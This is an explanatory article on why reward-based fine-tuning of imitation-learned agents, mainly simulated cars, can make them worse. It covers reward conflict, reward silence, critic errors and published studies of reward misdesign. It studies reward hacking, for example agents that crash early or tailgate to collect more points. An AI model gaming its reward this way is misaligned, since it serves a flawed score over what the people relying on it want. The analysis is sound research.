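# Why training on a reward after imitation learning can make an agent worse

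## What are imitation learning and reward-based fine-tuning, and what does "worse" mean here?

Imitation learning trains an agent (any program that acts step by step in an environment) on recordings of people doing a task. Reinforcement learning trains an agent on a reward, a number that the environment returns after each action. It makes actions that lead to high reward more likely and other actions less likely. Developers often use imitation learning first and reinforcement learning second. The second stage is called fine-tuning because it starts from a network that has already learned something. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, describe this order as standard practice in fields from robotics to language, and the second stage as critical to reaching human or superhuman performance.

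The second stage can also make an agent worse. It sometimes removes behaviour that people wanted, and it sometimes lowers the reward the agent earns, temporarily or permanently. Telling these two kinds of damage apart takes a few definitions.

Our example is a car in a simulator. Its developers first record a person driving and train a neural network to copy that person. Then the network drives on its own, the simulator scores each moment of the drive, and a learning algorithm changes the network to raise the score. *Improved Reinforcement Learning through Imitation Learning Pretraining Towards Image-based Autonomous Driving* (Wang and Chang, 2019) trains a network this way to turn a camera image and the current speed into throttle, brake and steering commands. Reinforcement learning starts from the weights the network learned by imitating a human driver.

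### Copying the driver

At each time step $t$, the car is in a state $s_t$, which includes its speed and position, the vehicles around it, the edges of the road, and the route ahead. It takes an action $a_t$, here a steering angle and a pressure on the accelerator or brake, and the simulator computes the next state. The policy $\pi$ is the rule the car uses to choose actions from what it observes, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. In practice, the policy is a neural network, and training changes the network's weights.

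Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. It treats driving as supervised learning, the same technique that teaches a network to label photographs: the recorded state is the input, and the driver's action is the correct answer. If $D$ is the set of recorded state-action pairs, training makes the following loss as small as possible:

$$L_{\text{BC}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

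In words: for every recorded moment, take the probability that the policy gives to what the driver did, take the negative logarithm of it, and average over all the moments. If the policy gives the driver's action a probability of 0.9, the loss for that moment is about 0.1. If it gives that action a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. (Steering angles vary continuously, so $\pi$ is then a probability density, and many developers simply penalise the squared distance between the predicted angle and the recorded one.)

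This formula includes nothing about what happens after the action, so a two-degree steering error gets the same penalty on an empty road as it does beside a lorry.

### Training on the score

The second stage brings in a reward $r(s,a)$. The native reward is the numerical score that comes with the task or simulator. Its designers wrote it, and they did not derive it from the driver whose behaviour the car copied. It might add a point for each metre of progress and subtract a hundred for a crash. The quantity to raise is the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a drive, with later rewards counting for less. Because traffic and the policy itself may involve chance, the objective is the average, or expected, return:

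$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 37 per cent as much as the same reward now.

A drive yields one total, and the total does not show which of several hundred steering movements earned it. Many algorithms therefore work with Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the return to expect if the car takes that action there and follows its policy from then on:

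$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\;\Big|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big]$$

A separate network, the critic, estimates these values, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates. The critic itself learns by temporal-difference (TD) learning. After each step the algorithm has the state $s$, the action $a$, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. It looks up the action $a'$ that the policy would take in $s'$, and moves the old estimate a small fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a better-informed one:

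$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The expression in brackets is the TD error, the amount by which the step turned out better or worse than the critic's estimate. Suppose the critic's value for holding the lane is 10, the reward for the step is 1, the critic's value for the next step is 8, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The better-informed estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, so the TD error is −1.8, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the old value drops to 9.82. The better-informed estimate depends on the critic's value for the next step, so a mistake in the value for one state spreads to the states that lead to it.

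Developers often keep a frozen copy of the cloned policy, called the reference policy, to compare with the policy being fine-tuned. Some also add a KL penalty, which grows as that policy's action probabilities move away from the reference policy's.

### Why developers add the second stage

A clone is accurate in the states that the human driver reached. Once it drives by itself, its actions determine which states come next. A slightly late turn leaves the car closer to the kerb than the driver ever came. The recordings contain no example of what to do there, so the next action is likely to be even worse. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such errors compound and gave a bound on the damage that grows with the square of the task's length.

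The reasoning behind the square is short. Suppose each time step costs at most 1, and the clone errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the driver's states. Over $T$ steps, the chance that the car leaves the driver's course at some point is at most $T\epsilon$. After that it may incur the full cost on every remaining step, of which there are at most $T$. Writing $C$ for the expected total cost of a drive,

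$$C(\text{clone}) \le C(\text{driver}) + T^2\epsilon$$

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that the extra cost does grow this way in some problems. For ten seconds of driving at 15 decisions a second, $T$ is 150. With one error per thousand decisions, isolated mistakes would add a cost of 0.15, whereas the compounding bound allows 22.5.

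The performance gap between the clone and the human driver grows only in proportion to $T$, rather than $T^2$, if the driver could recover from the clone's position within a few steps and the clone's error rate stays low in the states it reaches by itself. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without some assumption of this kind, no algorithm beats quadratic growth, even one that can consult the expert during training.

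These bounds understate the difficulty of steering because they count each action as right or wrong, and a predicted steering angle is almost never exactly right. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that in some control problems, the clone's error in operation exceeds its error on the recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This happens even when the expert and the clone are both smooth and deterministic and the system damps out disturbances by itself. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid this exponential growth, as can diffusion policies, which generate actions from a richer random distribution. Recordings that cover a wide enough spread of states also help.

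Reinforcement learning addresses compounding directly, because the car trains in the states that its own driving produces. It also addresses a separate weakness of clones, which copy the demonstrator's mistakes, such as braking late, along with the skill. Wagenmaker and colleagues, who allow for imperfect demonstrators, note that without reward information, one cannot in general use the recordings to get a policy that performs better than the clone. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), most of them at the self-driving company Waymo, add in *Imitation Is Not Enough* that recordings of dangerous situations are scarce and that the human driving in them may be poor. A penalty for collisions provides information that the recordings lack.

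### Two yardsticks

Whether the second stage has made the car worse depends on what one measures. One option is to let the car drive many times, add up the native reward for each drive, and average the totals. This is easy and repeatable, but it doesn't show whether the designers wrote a good score.

The other yardstick is human preference, meaning what people want from the car, which can't be measured directly. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) hold that a reward is unnecessary because the aim is behaviour that people want, and that the ultimate source of information about preference is what people do. Many driving papers report success rate and route completion, which don't fit neatly under either yardstick. Peng and colleagues use them as proxies for preference, after making sure that their human subjects knew how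 the simulator computes them. These figures show whether the car arrived but little about how it drove.

The easiest measure of preference to compute is similarity to human actions. Researchers feed recorded states to the policy and compare its actions with the driver's, using the cloning loss or a plain distance. This treats the driver's mistakes as correct. It also penalises acceptable actions that this particular driver didn't choose. For example, one person pulls out early to pass a parked van and another waits, and most passengers would be content with either. Finally, it covers only the states that the driver reached, and Simchowitz and colleagues proved that a policy can have a very small error on those states but a large one on the road. Comparing whole paths instead of single actions avoids this last problem, but a car can do well on one measure and badly on the other. *Towards an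 Autonomous Test Driver* (2024), a paper on modelling racing drivers, treats the two as separate measures.

A supervisor can instead watch the car drive and take over when necessary. An intervention is a takeover during training in which the person also shows the agent what to do, and the intervention rate is the share of time steps for which the person has control. Peng and colleagues, who also train on interventions by fitting "proxy values" to them in place of reward, treat the absence of an intervention as a sign that the car is doing what people want. They explicitly assume that the supervisor is always attentive and always demonstrates desired actions. They report that most interventions happen in near-accidents or when the agent performs poorly, which suggests that people rarely intervene over milder dislikes, such as driving that feels a bit abrupt. The rate also depends on the supervisor,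 since a nervous person takes over earlier than a tired one even when the driving is the same.

Ratings measure people's opinions of the agent directly. Peng and colleagues used a questionnaire with five-point scales for compliance (whether the agent's behaviour fits the person's intent), performance (whether it can do the task) and stress (how taxing it was to train). Ratings can capture a jerky ride that nobody would intervene to stop. But the raters here had trained the agent themselves, and the performance score is supposed to drop if the agent forgets something they taught it several times, so the ratings reflect how training went as well as how the finished agent drives. Asking people to pick the better of two recorded drives avoids differences in how strictly they use a scale, but not differences in taste.

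### Three causes of getting worse

**Reward conflict** means that a behaviour other than the one people want earns more reward. Suppose the simulator gives points for metres covered, and the human driver left a generous gap behind the car in front. An agent that closes the gap covers more metres and earns more points. Under reward conflict, the agent collects more reward while people's preference for its behaviour falls.

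**Reward silence** means that the reward does not distinguish the behaviour people want from the alternatives, so training on it does nothing to preserve that behaviour. In the reward that Lu and colleagues wrote, for example, the collision part is $\min(d - 1, 0)$, where $d$ is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, so it is zero whenever that distance is a metre or more. The off-road part is also zero as long as the car stays at least a metre inside the road's edge. Every drive that keeps both margins scores zero, whether it is smooth or lurching. Lu and colleagues did this on purpose, and kept a cloning term in the training objective to supply natural driving. They warned that a policy trained by reinforcement learning alone may be "technically safe but unnatural". Without the cloning term, smoothness can erode, because changes that help the network avoid collisions also alter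 what it does elsewhere, and the reward does not penalise the loss of smoothness. Under reward silence, human preference falls while the reward collected stays level or rises for unrelated reasons.

**Optimisation failure** is a drop in the reward the agent collects, caused by the training process. For example, a critic with poor estimates can push a well-cloned policy towards actions that earn less. Human preference for the agent's behaviour usually falls too.

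In principle, a developer can separate the causes by holding the rest of the drive fixed and comparing the returns, under the native reward, of the behaviour the car lost and the one that replaced it. A higher return for the replacement suggests reward conflict, an equal return suggests reward silence, and a lower return suggests optimisation failure. The rest of the drive must be held fixed because a single training run can contain all three at once. A car might stop signalling, which doesn't affect its score, follow other cars more closely, which earns points, and start clipping kerbs it used to clear, which loses points. If the car gains more points from following closely than it loses from clipping kerbs, its total rises, and a developer who watches only the total will miss the optimisation failure.

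## How can a task's reward disagree with what people want?

Reward conflict and reward silence are faults in the reward, so they can make an agent worse even when training works as intended. Starting from a good clone doesn't prevent this, because the recordings affect where training begins but not which policy earns the most reward.

### What determines the best policy

The highest Q-values that any policy can reach, written $Q^*$, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

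$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

In words, the value of an action is the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. A policy that always takes the action with the highest $Q^*$ gets the highest possible return. The equation contains the reward, the discount factor and, through the average over next states $s'$, the environment, but not the recordings or the initial weights. The optimum is therefore the same whether a developer starts from a clone of an excellent driver or from random weights.

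The starting point still matters in practice, since training usually stops short of the optimum and a clone reaches useful states sooner. But a preference that appears only in the demonstrations lasts just until an update disturbs it, because the reward does nothing to preserve it. Adding a cloning loss or a KL penalty changes what training maximises, so the demonstrations then affect the optimum.

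The environment's rules matter as much as the reward. Suppose an agent loses 0.1 points per step and 5 points for a crash, which ends the drive, and the route takes 100 steps. Driving to the end loses 10 points, so the best policy is to crash at once. If the drive continued after a crash, crashing would only add to the loss. highway-env's *Rewards*, a documentation page for a driving simulator, forbids negative rewards because they may lead an agent to end the drive early by crashing. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts cases of reward hacking, in which an agent obtains reward in an unintended way, by whether the reward is flawed or the environment is under-constrained. Designers usually fix a flawed reward by changing what they reward, and an under-constrained environment by removing bugs or enforcing rules they had left implicit. The boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment specify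 the task together.

### A driving reward, worked through

Peng and colleagues ran many of their experiments in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. Its reward at each step is

$$r = \Delta d + 0.1\,\frac{v}{v_{\max}} - 5c$$

where $\Delta d$ is progress along the route in metres, $v$ is the car's speed, $v_{\max}$ is the speed limit, and $c$ is 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise. On the last step the car receives only a terminal reward, which is +10 for arriving and −5 for leaving the road. (Peng and colleagues print the collision term with a plus sign, but the simulator's documentation, MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, lists it as a penalty.)

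Compare two 300-metre trips without a collision, one at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and one at 20 (72 km/h). The two speeds and a limit of 20 metres per second are assumptions, and the sums are our own. The step length of 0.1 seconds and the discount factor of 0.99 are the ones that Peng and colleagues used. The slow car earns 1 point for progress and 0.05 for speed on each of 299 steps, then 10 for arriving:

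$$1.05 \times \frac{1-0.99^{299}}{1-0.99} + 10 \times 0.99^{299} \approx 100$$

The fast car earns 2 points for progress and 0.1 for speed on each of 149 steps, then the same 10:

$$2.1 \times \frac{1-0.99^{149}}{1-0.99} + 10 \times 0.99^{149} \approx 165$$

| | 10 m/s | 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 300 | 150 |
| Reward per ordinary step | 1.05 | 2.10 |
| Total without discounting | 324 | 323 |
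| Discounted return | 100 | 165 |

The fast car's lead comes from the discount factor. MetaDrive describes the speed term as an incentive to drive fast, but over a fixed route the term adds about 15 points at either speed before discounting, because the fast car gets twice as much per step for half as many steps. At ten steps a second, a discount factor of 0.99 halves the weight of a reward about every seven seconds, so the points from the second half of the slow trip count for little.

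Suppose the passengers would rather do 36 km/h because the traffic is heavy. With discounting, the reward conflicts with their preference. Without discounting, the two trips differ by about one point in 324, so the reward barely favors either. Knox, Allievi and colleagues note in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) that researchers generally regard the undiscounted sum as the correct objective for tasks with a definite end, but that nearly all the driving papers they examined use discounting because it helps deep networks learn. Developers can therefore introduce a conflict with what passengers want by choosing a setting for technical reasons.

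A collision deducts 5 points, which is what the car earns for five metres of progress. The fast car covers that distance in a quarter of a second. Its 65-point lead would offset the penalties for a dozen collisions, though a collision also tends to slow the car, so the total loss is larger. In the version of the simulator meant for safety research, the drive continues after a crash because frequent endings would make training too hard. Leaving the road does end the drive, and the car loses all the points it would have earned on the rest of the route.

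The formula leaves out following distance and smoothness. Omitting following distance produces reward conflict, since closing the gap earns points. Omitting smoothness can produce either reward silence or reward conflict. Small jerks of the steering wheel that neither slow the car nor take it off the road don't change the total, so they are a case of reward silence. Hard acceleration is also rough on passengers, but it saves time, so the reward conflicts with comfort. In general, an omission becomes a conflict when improving the omitted quality would reduce a rewarded one.

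highway-env leaves out following distance on purpose. Its designers expect a safe gap to emerge from training, because the car in front could brake at any time and a car that keeps its distance is less likely to hit it. This is a reasonable hope if the simulated traffic does brake suddenly and a collision costs enough. At MetaDrive's price, an agent that saves several seconds by following closely can afford an occasional bump.

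Peng and colleagues, who also tried adding this reward to human interventions, suspect that it may not match human preference. Their measurements offer weak evidence for this. Their human drivers reached the destination in 97 per cent of episodes, with 0.39 crashes per episode and an average return of 348. Soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learned from the native reward without demonstrations, had a higher return of 387, although it arrived in only 82 per cent of episodes and crashed 0.73 times per episode. However, its crash figure varied widely across the five training runs, and two other standard algorithms had lower returns than the humans. The undiscounted return also depends heavily on the length of the route, and MetaDrive generates its roads at random.

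### How published rewards compare with human judgement

To find out how common such faults are, Knox and colleagues gathered 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine learning venues. They studied ten of them closely, largely by writing to the researchers. In their main test, which requires no training, they add up the reward for each of two drives that people would clearly rank, then check whether the totals give the same ranking.

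Knox and colleagues compared the total reward for a car that stays parked with the total for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could calculate both totals for nine of the ten rewards in their sample, after assuming some speeds and route lengths, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher total. They didn't poll anyone, but presumed that any appropriate group of stakeholders would rather leave the car parked than send it to a certain collision. That presumption seems safe. MetaDrive's reward was not in their sample, but it fails the same test. A car that covers 150 metres at 10 metres per second and then crashes collects about 150 points, while a parked car collects none.

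The two remaining rewards ranked the drives correctly, so Knox and colleagues measured how much risk they tolerated. They added a third drive, a successful trip, and found the probability of success $p$ at which driving and staying parked have the same average total $G$:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

In one illustration, the total reward is −5 for parking, 10 for a successful trip and −10 for a crash. Then $p$ is 0.25, so driving earns more reward on average than parking if more than one trip in four succeeds. At that threshold, a car on a one-kilometre route would crash once every 0.83 kilometres.

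Knox and colleagues compared these break-even rates with the crash rates of American drivers. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old, whose crash rate is a rough estimate. The strictest reward would still favour driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. One of the nine came from a racing game, and the researchers say real-world safety standards shouldn't apply to it.

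Developers keep collision penalties low because an untrained car crashes constantly, and if the penalty is too high, the car may learn to stay still. Knox and colleagues reply that developers can prevent this by starting with a good enough policy, or with a small penalty that rises to its proper size as the car improves. Behavioural cloning can supply such a policy, so a penalty that made sense for training from scratch may be far too low for fine-tuning a clone, which can already move.

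Even a reward for progress can fail to rank drives as people would. Knox and colleagues imagine one ride service that always stops exactly halfway and another that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Both make the same average progress, but they would choose the second for their own commutes. MetaDrive's arrival bonus favours the second service, but by less than 5 points out of about 160.

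Another frequent fault is rewarding the means instead of the end. Thirteen of the 19 papers used reward shaping, which gives extra points for behaviour that usually helps, such as staying near the centre of the lane. But a good driver sometimes has reason to break such rules. One reward penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. In a paper on race driving, the researchers reported that their cars missed the optimal path partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track. If a developer cloned a skilled racing driver and then trained the clone on that reward, training would push the clone away from the driver's better line.

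Even a small reward for an intermediate step can lead an agent to stop pursuing the goal. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the goal gives a large reward $M$, but the agent then spends a long time in an ordinary state before it can get more reward. The designer mistakenly also gives a reward of $M/20$ for each step spent in a state that is useful only for reaching the goal. If a round trip to the goal takes more than 20 steps, the agent gets more reward on average by staying in that state forever.

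Trial and error catches some of these faults. All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward until the trained car drove satisfactorily. But this tunes the reward to one algorithm and one length of training. Knox and colleagues suspect that researchers train longer with the final reward than they did while testing it, which gives new problems time to appear. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that autonomous-driving researchers put too little emphasis on reward design. It adds that good driving depends on the region, the weather and the kind of road, so a fixed reward formula may suit one setting but not another.

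### When can one reward stand in for another?

An imperfect reward would be harmless if raising it could never reduce what people want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this idea into a definition. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}$ be the expected return under the reward used in training, and $J_{\text{true}}$ the expected return under a reward that captures exactly what people want. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

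$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

A proxy is unhackable if switching from one policy to another can never raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that if all stochastic policies are allowed, meaning all the ways of assigning probabilities to actions, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant and so provides no guidance.

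The result follows from the fact that expected return is a weighted sum. If $d_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less, then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

If a policy gives every action some probability, a developer could shift its visits slightly in any way the environment permits. If the two rewards put different weights on the visits, some small shift raises one sum and lowers the other. For example, a car might accelerate hard slightly more often, which would increase its progress a little but make the ride a little less comfortable.

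This standard is demanding because one bad pair of policies is enough to fail it, even if training would never come near either of them. The theorem also doesn't estimate how much harm would result. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares only two policies, a chosen reference policy and the policy that is optimal under a corrected reward, and proves that the corrected reward is unhackable within that pair. This narrower comparison is more useful to someone fine-tuning a clone, because it concerns whether people would be worse off with the trained policy than with the original clone.

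*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies rewards that leave out some of what people care about. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources and each have a minimum level. The proxy reward covers only some of these attributes and strictly increases with each one it includes. Under these assumptions, if optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the agent could raise the proxy further by lowering an omitted attribute and spending the freed resources on one the proxy includes. For any given level of wellbeing, people end up below it if the minimums are low enough.

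The theorem's assumption about competition matters a great deal for driving. Comfort competes with journey time, so a reward for progress reduces comfort as far as the car and the road allow. Signalling before a turn doesn't reduce progress, so the theorem, which covers reward conflict but not reward silence, doesn't apply to it.

Adding the missing attributes doesn't fully solve the problem. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to proxies that include every attribute people care about, and finds conditions under which optimising them still leads to partly or wholly catastrophic outcomes. MetaDrive has a milder version of this problem. Its reward includes both collisions and progress, but the penalty for a crash only cancels the reward for five metres of progress.

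### Early attempts to learn the reward from people

Developers can also learn a reward from human judgements. Two studies tried this on Atari video games before developers did it for language models. The games have a score, which the researchers could hide from the agent and use afterwards to check the result.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They then fitted a network that assigns a reward $\hat r$ to each moment, so that the clip with the higher total is more likely to be the one people chose:

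$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1} + e^{\hat R_2}}$$

Here $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ are the clips' total predicted rewards. A clip whose total is 1 point higher has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. In practice the researchers also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then maximised the predicted reward while people kept comparing new clips.

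Christiano and colleagues, who also tested simulated robots, trained agents on human feedback and hoped to do nearly as well as training on the task's own reward. On some tasks, human feedback did better. They suggest that people had provided a better-shaped reward, one that gives an agent more guidance on its way to the goal. Because they measured success by the task's own reward, the result shows that a reward can define success correctly and still be hard to learn from, not that it conflicted with what people wanted. They also used about an hour of feedback to teach behaviours that had no obvious formula, such as driving with the flow of traffic.

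In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) first trained an agent to imitate human play, then trained it on a reward learned from comparisons of clips. They reported that this agent beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. In Private Eye, which requires long exploration, they described training on the learned reward as "seriously damaging".

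A difference between people's preferences and the game's score is unlikely to explain this damage, because in most of the experiments a program chose between clips according to the score. Errors in the learned reward are a more likely cause, perhaps together with optimisation failure. The damage did not occur when Ibarz and colleagues automatically labelled clips of human play as better than clips of the agent's early play. This labelling put information from the demonstrations into the reward, so they could affect which behaviour received the most reward as well as the agent's behaviour at the start of training.

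### When departing from the human is an improvement

A clone copies its demonstrator's mistakes, so some of the behavior that the second stage removes is worth removing. Ibarz and colleagues found that demonstrations harmed performance in the racing game Enduro, which they attributed to the expert's relatively poor play. Enduro was the only game in which the trained agents outscored the human under every condition. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, the human drivers crashed about four times in every ten episodes. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that poor human actions harm their method, which learns without a reward. They suggest having the simulator assign a penalty to rare, clearly bad events and training the agent under a limit on that penalty. So even a method designed to avoid rewards may need something like one when its demonstrators make mistakes.

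The distance between an agent's actions and the human's doesn't show whether the agent has become better or worse. Knox and colleagues mention that late braking can frighten passengers even when the stop turns out to be safe, so most passengers would welcome a fine-tuned car that brakes earlier than its driver did. But that car would match the recordings less well, as would one that follows the car ahead too closely, which most passengers would dislike.

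Separating the two takes both the comparison of returns described earlier and a human judgement. Knox and colleagues also propose a version of this comparison. If a drive has a higher return with the suspect behaviour than without it, the reward encourages that behaviour. This is a fault if people who see both versions prefer the one without it.

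## Why does performance often drop at the start of reward-based training?

An agent that has learned to imitate well often earns less reward after the first few thousand steps of reinforcement learning than it did before. This can happen even when the reward describes exactly what people want, in which case the cause is an optimisation failure. Some agents recover and end up well above their starting level, while others never regain it.

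Wang, White and White (2025), in *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, measure the drop by comparing a policy's performance just before fine-tuning, $p_0$, with its worst performance during fine-tuning, $p_{\min}$:

$$\text{degradation} = \frac{p_{\min} - p_0}{p_0}$$

A car whose return falls from 300 to 60 has a degradation of −0.8. Because the formula takes the worst of many noisy measurements, the result tends to be slightly negative even for a policy that never changes, but the drops Wang and colleagues report are far larger.

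In one study, researchers fine-tuned near-optimal policies for simulated robots with four algorithms, three of which had some protection against this drop. One kept a frozen copy of the original policy, another used a KL penalty, and a third used ten critics instead of one. Averaged over 15 runs, every algorithm lost performance in at least one of the two environments. In a second experiment, the researchers used soft actor-critic to fine-tune policies of varying quality. In two of three environments, all the policies fell to nearly the level of random behaviour before recovering, and in the third, the better policies fell further than the worse ones. All of them eventually overtook agents trained from scratch.

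These policies came from offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy and usually a critic on recordings that include rewards, without letting the agent act. A policy trained by behavioural cloning starts with a further disadvantage, because cloning doesn't produce a critic.

### A good policy with an untrained critic

A developer who has only a clone usually starts reinforcement learning with random weights in the critic, so its estimates are unrelated to driving until it has learned from the reward. Suppose the car reaches a bend and the clone correctly turns the wheel by 10 degrees. If the critic values a 10-degree turn at 0.2 and a 14-degree turn at 0.5, the algorithm shifts the policy towards 14 degrees, and the car starts to turn too sharply.

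TD learning corrects the critic slowly, because each correction relies partly on the critic's value for the next state, which is also arbitrary at first. Meanwhile, the policy keeps changing, and each change takes the car further from the states that the human driver visited. Errors then compound as they do for any cloned policy, and updates based on the inaccurate critic keep adding new ones.

How easily the policy recovers depends on the reward. If the car earns points for every metre, even poor driving gives some information about which actions are better. Many robotics tasks have a sparse reward, such as 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. If the policy stops completing the task, every attempt earns 0. The critic then learns that every action is worth 0, which is accurate for the current policy but doesn't help it learn to complete the task again.

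Performance can drop after very little training. In StackCube, a simulated robot arm has to put a red cube on top of a green one. A clone that could do this began to fail after 100 gradient steps (small changes to its weights) with a randomly initialised critic. It still grasped the red cube but could no longer place it precisely. After 200 gradient steps, it struggled to grasp the cube.

In *Watch and Match*, Haldar, Mathur and colleagues (2022) describe the same problem in a navigation task. They trained an agent to imitate a single demonstration of a route around an obstacle, then fine-tuned it with an untrained critic, and it performed worse than before. Their reward measured how closely the agent's path matched the demonstration, so a conflict between the reward and the demonstrator is unlikely to explain the drop. This was one illustrative task, and they don't say how large the drop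 was.

A larger comparison is harder to interpret. In *Policy Decorator*, Yuan, Mu and colleagues (2025) tried to improve clones on eight simulated manipulation tasks, including StackCube and a task that requires inserting a peg with 3 millimetres of clearance. Most of their attempts to fine-tune the clones directly went badly. They suspect that the untrained critic gave the policy a meaningless training signal that quickly degraded it. They also blame the length of the tasks, because fine-tuning began to work when they shortened the tasks. They suggest another cause for diffusion policies, which may plan 16 actions but carry out only the first eight, leaving no clear way to train the other eight.

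### Pre-training the critic

One remedy is to train the critic before the policy starts to change, which developers can do with offline reinforcement learning if the recordings include rewards. But the recordings only show the results of actions that someone took. The critic has to estimate the value of every other action, and a policy trained to maximize those estimates will favor actions whose values are overestimated.

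Wang and colleagues consider such overestimates a likely cause of the drop. Suppose the recordings never show a car on the hard shoulder, and the critic assigns a value of 100 to being there and 80 to holding the lane. The car drives well until a random exploratory movement takes it onto the shoulder. TD learning then raises the value of swerving because it leads to a state valued at 100. The car keeps swerving until enough bad outcomes have lowered the shoulder's value.

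They found some evidence for this in their own agents. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning with soft actor-critic, by which time performance had usually fallen, the policy had moved towards actions that the original critic valued highly but the original policy had avoided.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline reinforcement learning method, guards against overestimates by lowering the critic's values for actions the policy would choose and raising them for actions in the recordings. This discourages the policy from choosing untested actions, but it can make all the values far too low.

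### Values on the wrong scale

A critic can rank the actions correctly and still cause a drop if its values are on the wrong scale. Suppose the human driver's action is worth 80 but the critic values it at 10, and a poor action is worth 40 but the critic values it at 5. The policy starts by choosing the human action, then tries the poor one while exploring. If each try produces a better-informed estimate of 40 and the learning rate is 0.1, the critic's value for the poor action rises from 5 to 8.5 after one try and to 11.65 after two. This is higher than the 10 it gives the human action, so the policy switches. As the agent repeats the poor action, the critic's value for it approaches the correct value of 40. The value for the human action stays at 10 because the agent has stopped taking it, and the return stays at half its former level until the agent tries the human action again.

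If the agent had taken the human action a few more times before exploring, the critic would have raised its estimate of that action's value and the policy would not have switched to another action. In real driving, though, steering is continuous and the car passes through thousands of different states, so in many of them the agent is likely to try a worse action first.

The general argument comes from *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023), which trained CQL on recordings of a robot arm picking up objects and then fine-tuned it. Performance began at about half the maximum score, dropped sharply, and took a large part of the new experience to recover. The critic's average value had been much too low before fine-tuning, and performance recovered as the values rose to the correct range. This timing fits the paper's explanation that the low values caused the drop, but doesn't prove it.

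Their remedy is to stop the pessimism from going too far. They choose a comparison policy $\mu$, in practice whatever policy produced the recordings, and estimate its average return $V^{\mu}(s)$ from each recorded state by adding up the rewards that followed. They call a critic calibrated if its average value for the trained policy's actions is at least as high:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big] \ge V^{\mu}(s)$$

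CQL's pessimism comes from a term in the critic's loss, which is the average value of the policy's actions minus the average value of the recorded ones. Cal-QL changes one part of it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[\max\big(Q(s,a),\,V^{\mu}(s)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

Once a value falls below $V^{\mu}(s)$, the maximum no longer depends on it, so the term stops pushing it down. In the driving example, suppose the people who made the recordings averaged 75 points from this state. A calibrated critic would assign the current policy a value of at least 75, so the policy would not switch to an action correctly valued at 40. It might still switch to an action worth 77, but its return would then drop by only 3 points.

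On 11 simulated tasks, Cal-QL raised the average score from 44 to 90 out of 100, while CQL raised it from 42 to 71. CQL ended lower than it began on two tasks. The larger drop was from 55 to 13, on a task in which a robot hand turns a pen. Cal-QL rose from 79 to 99 on the same task. Nakamoto and colleagues also measured the average shortfall during fine-tuning, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible, and found 0.22 for Cal-QL and 0.41 for CQL.

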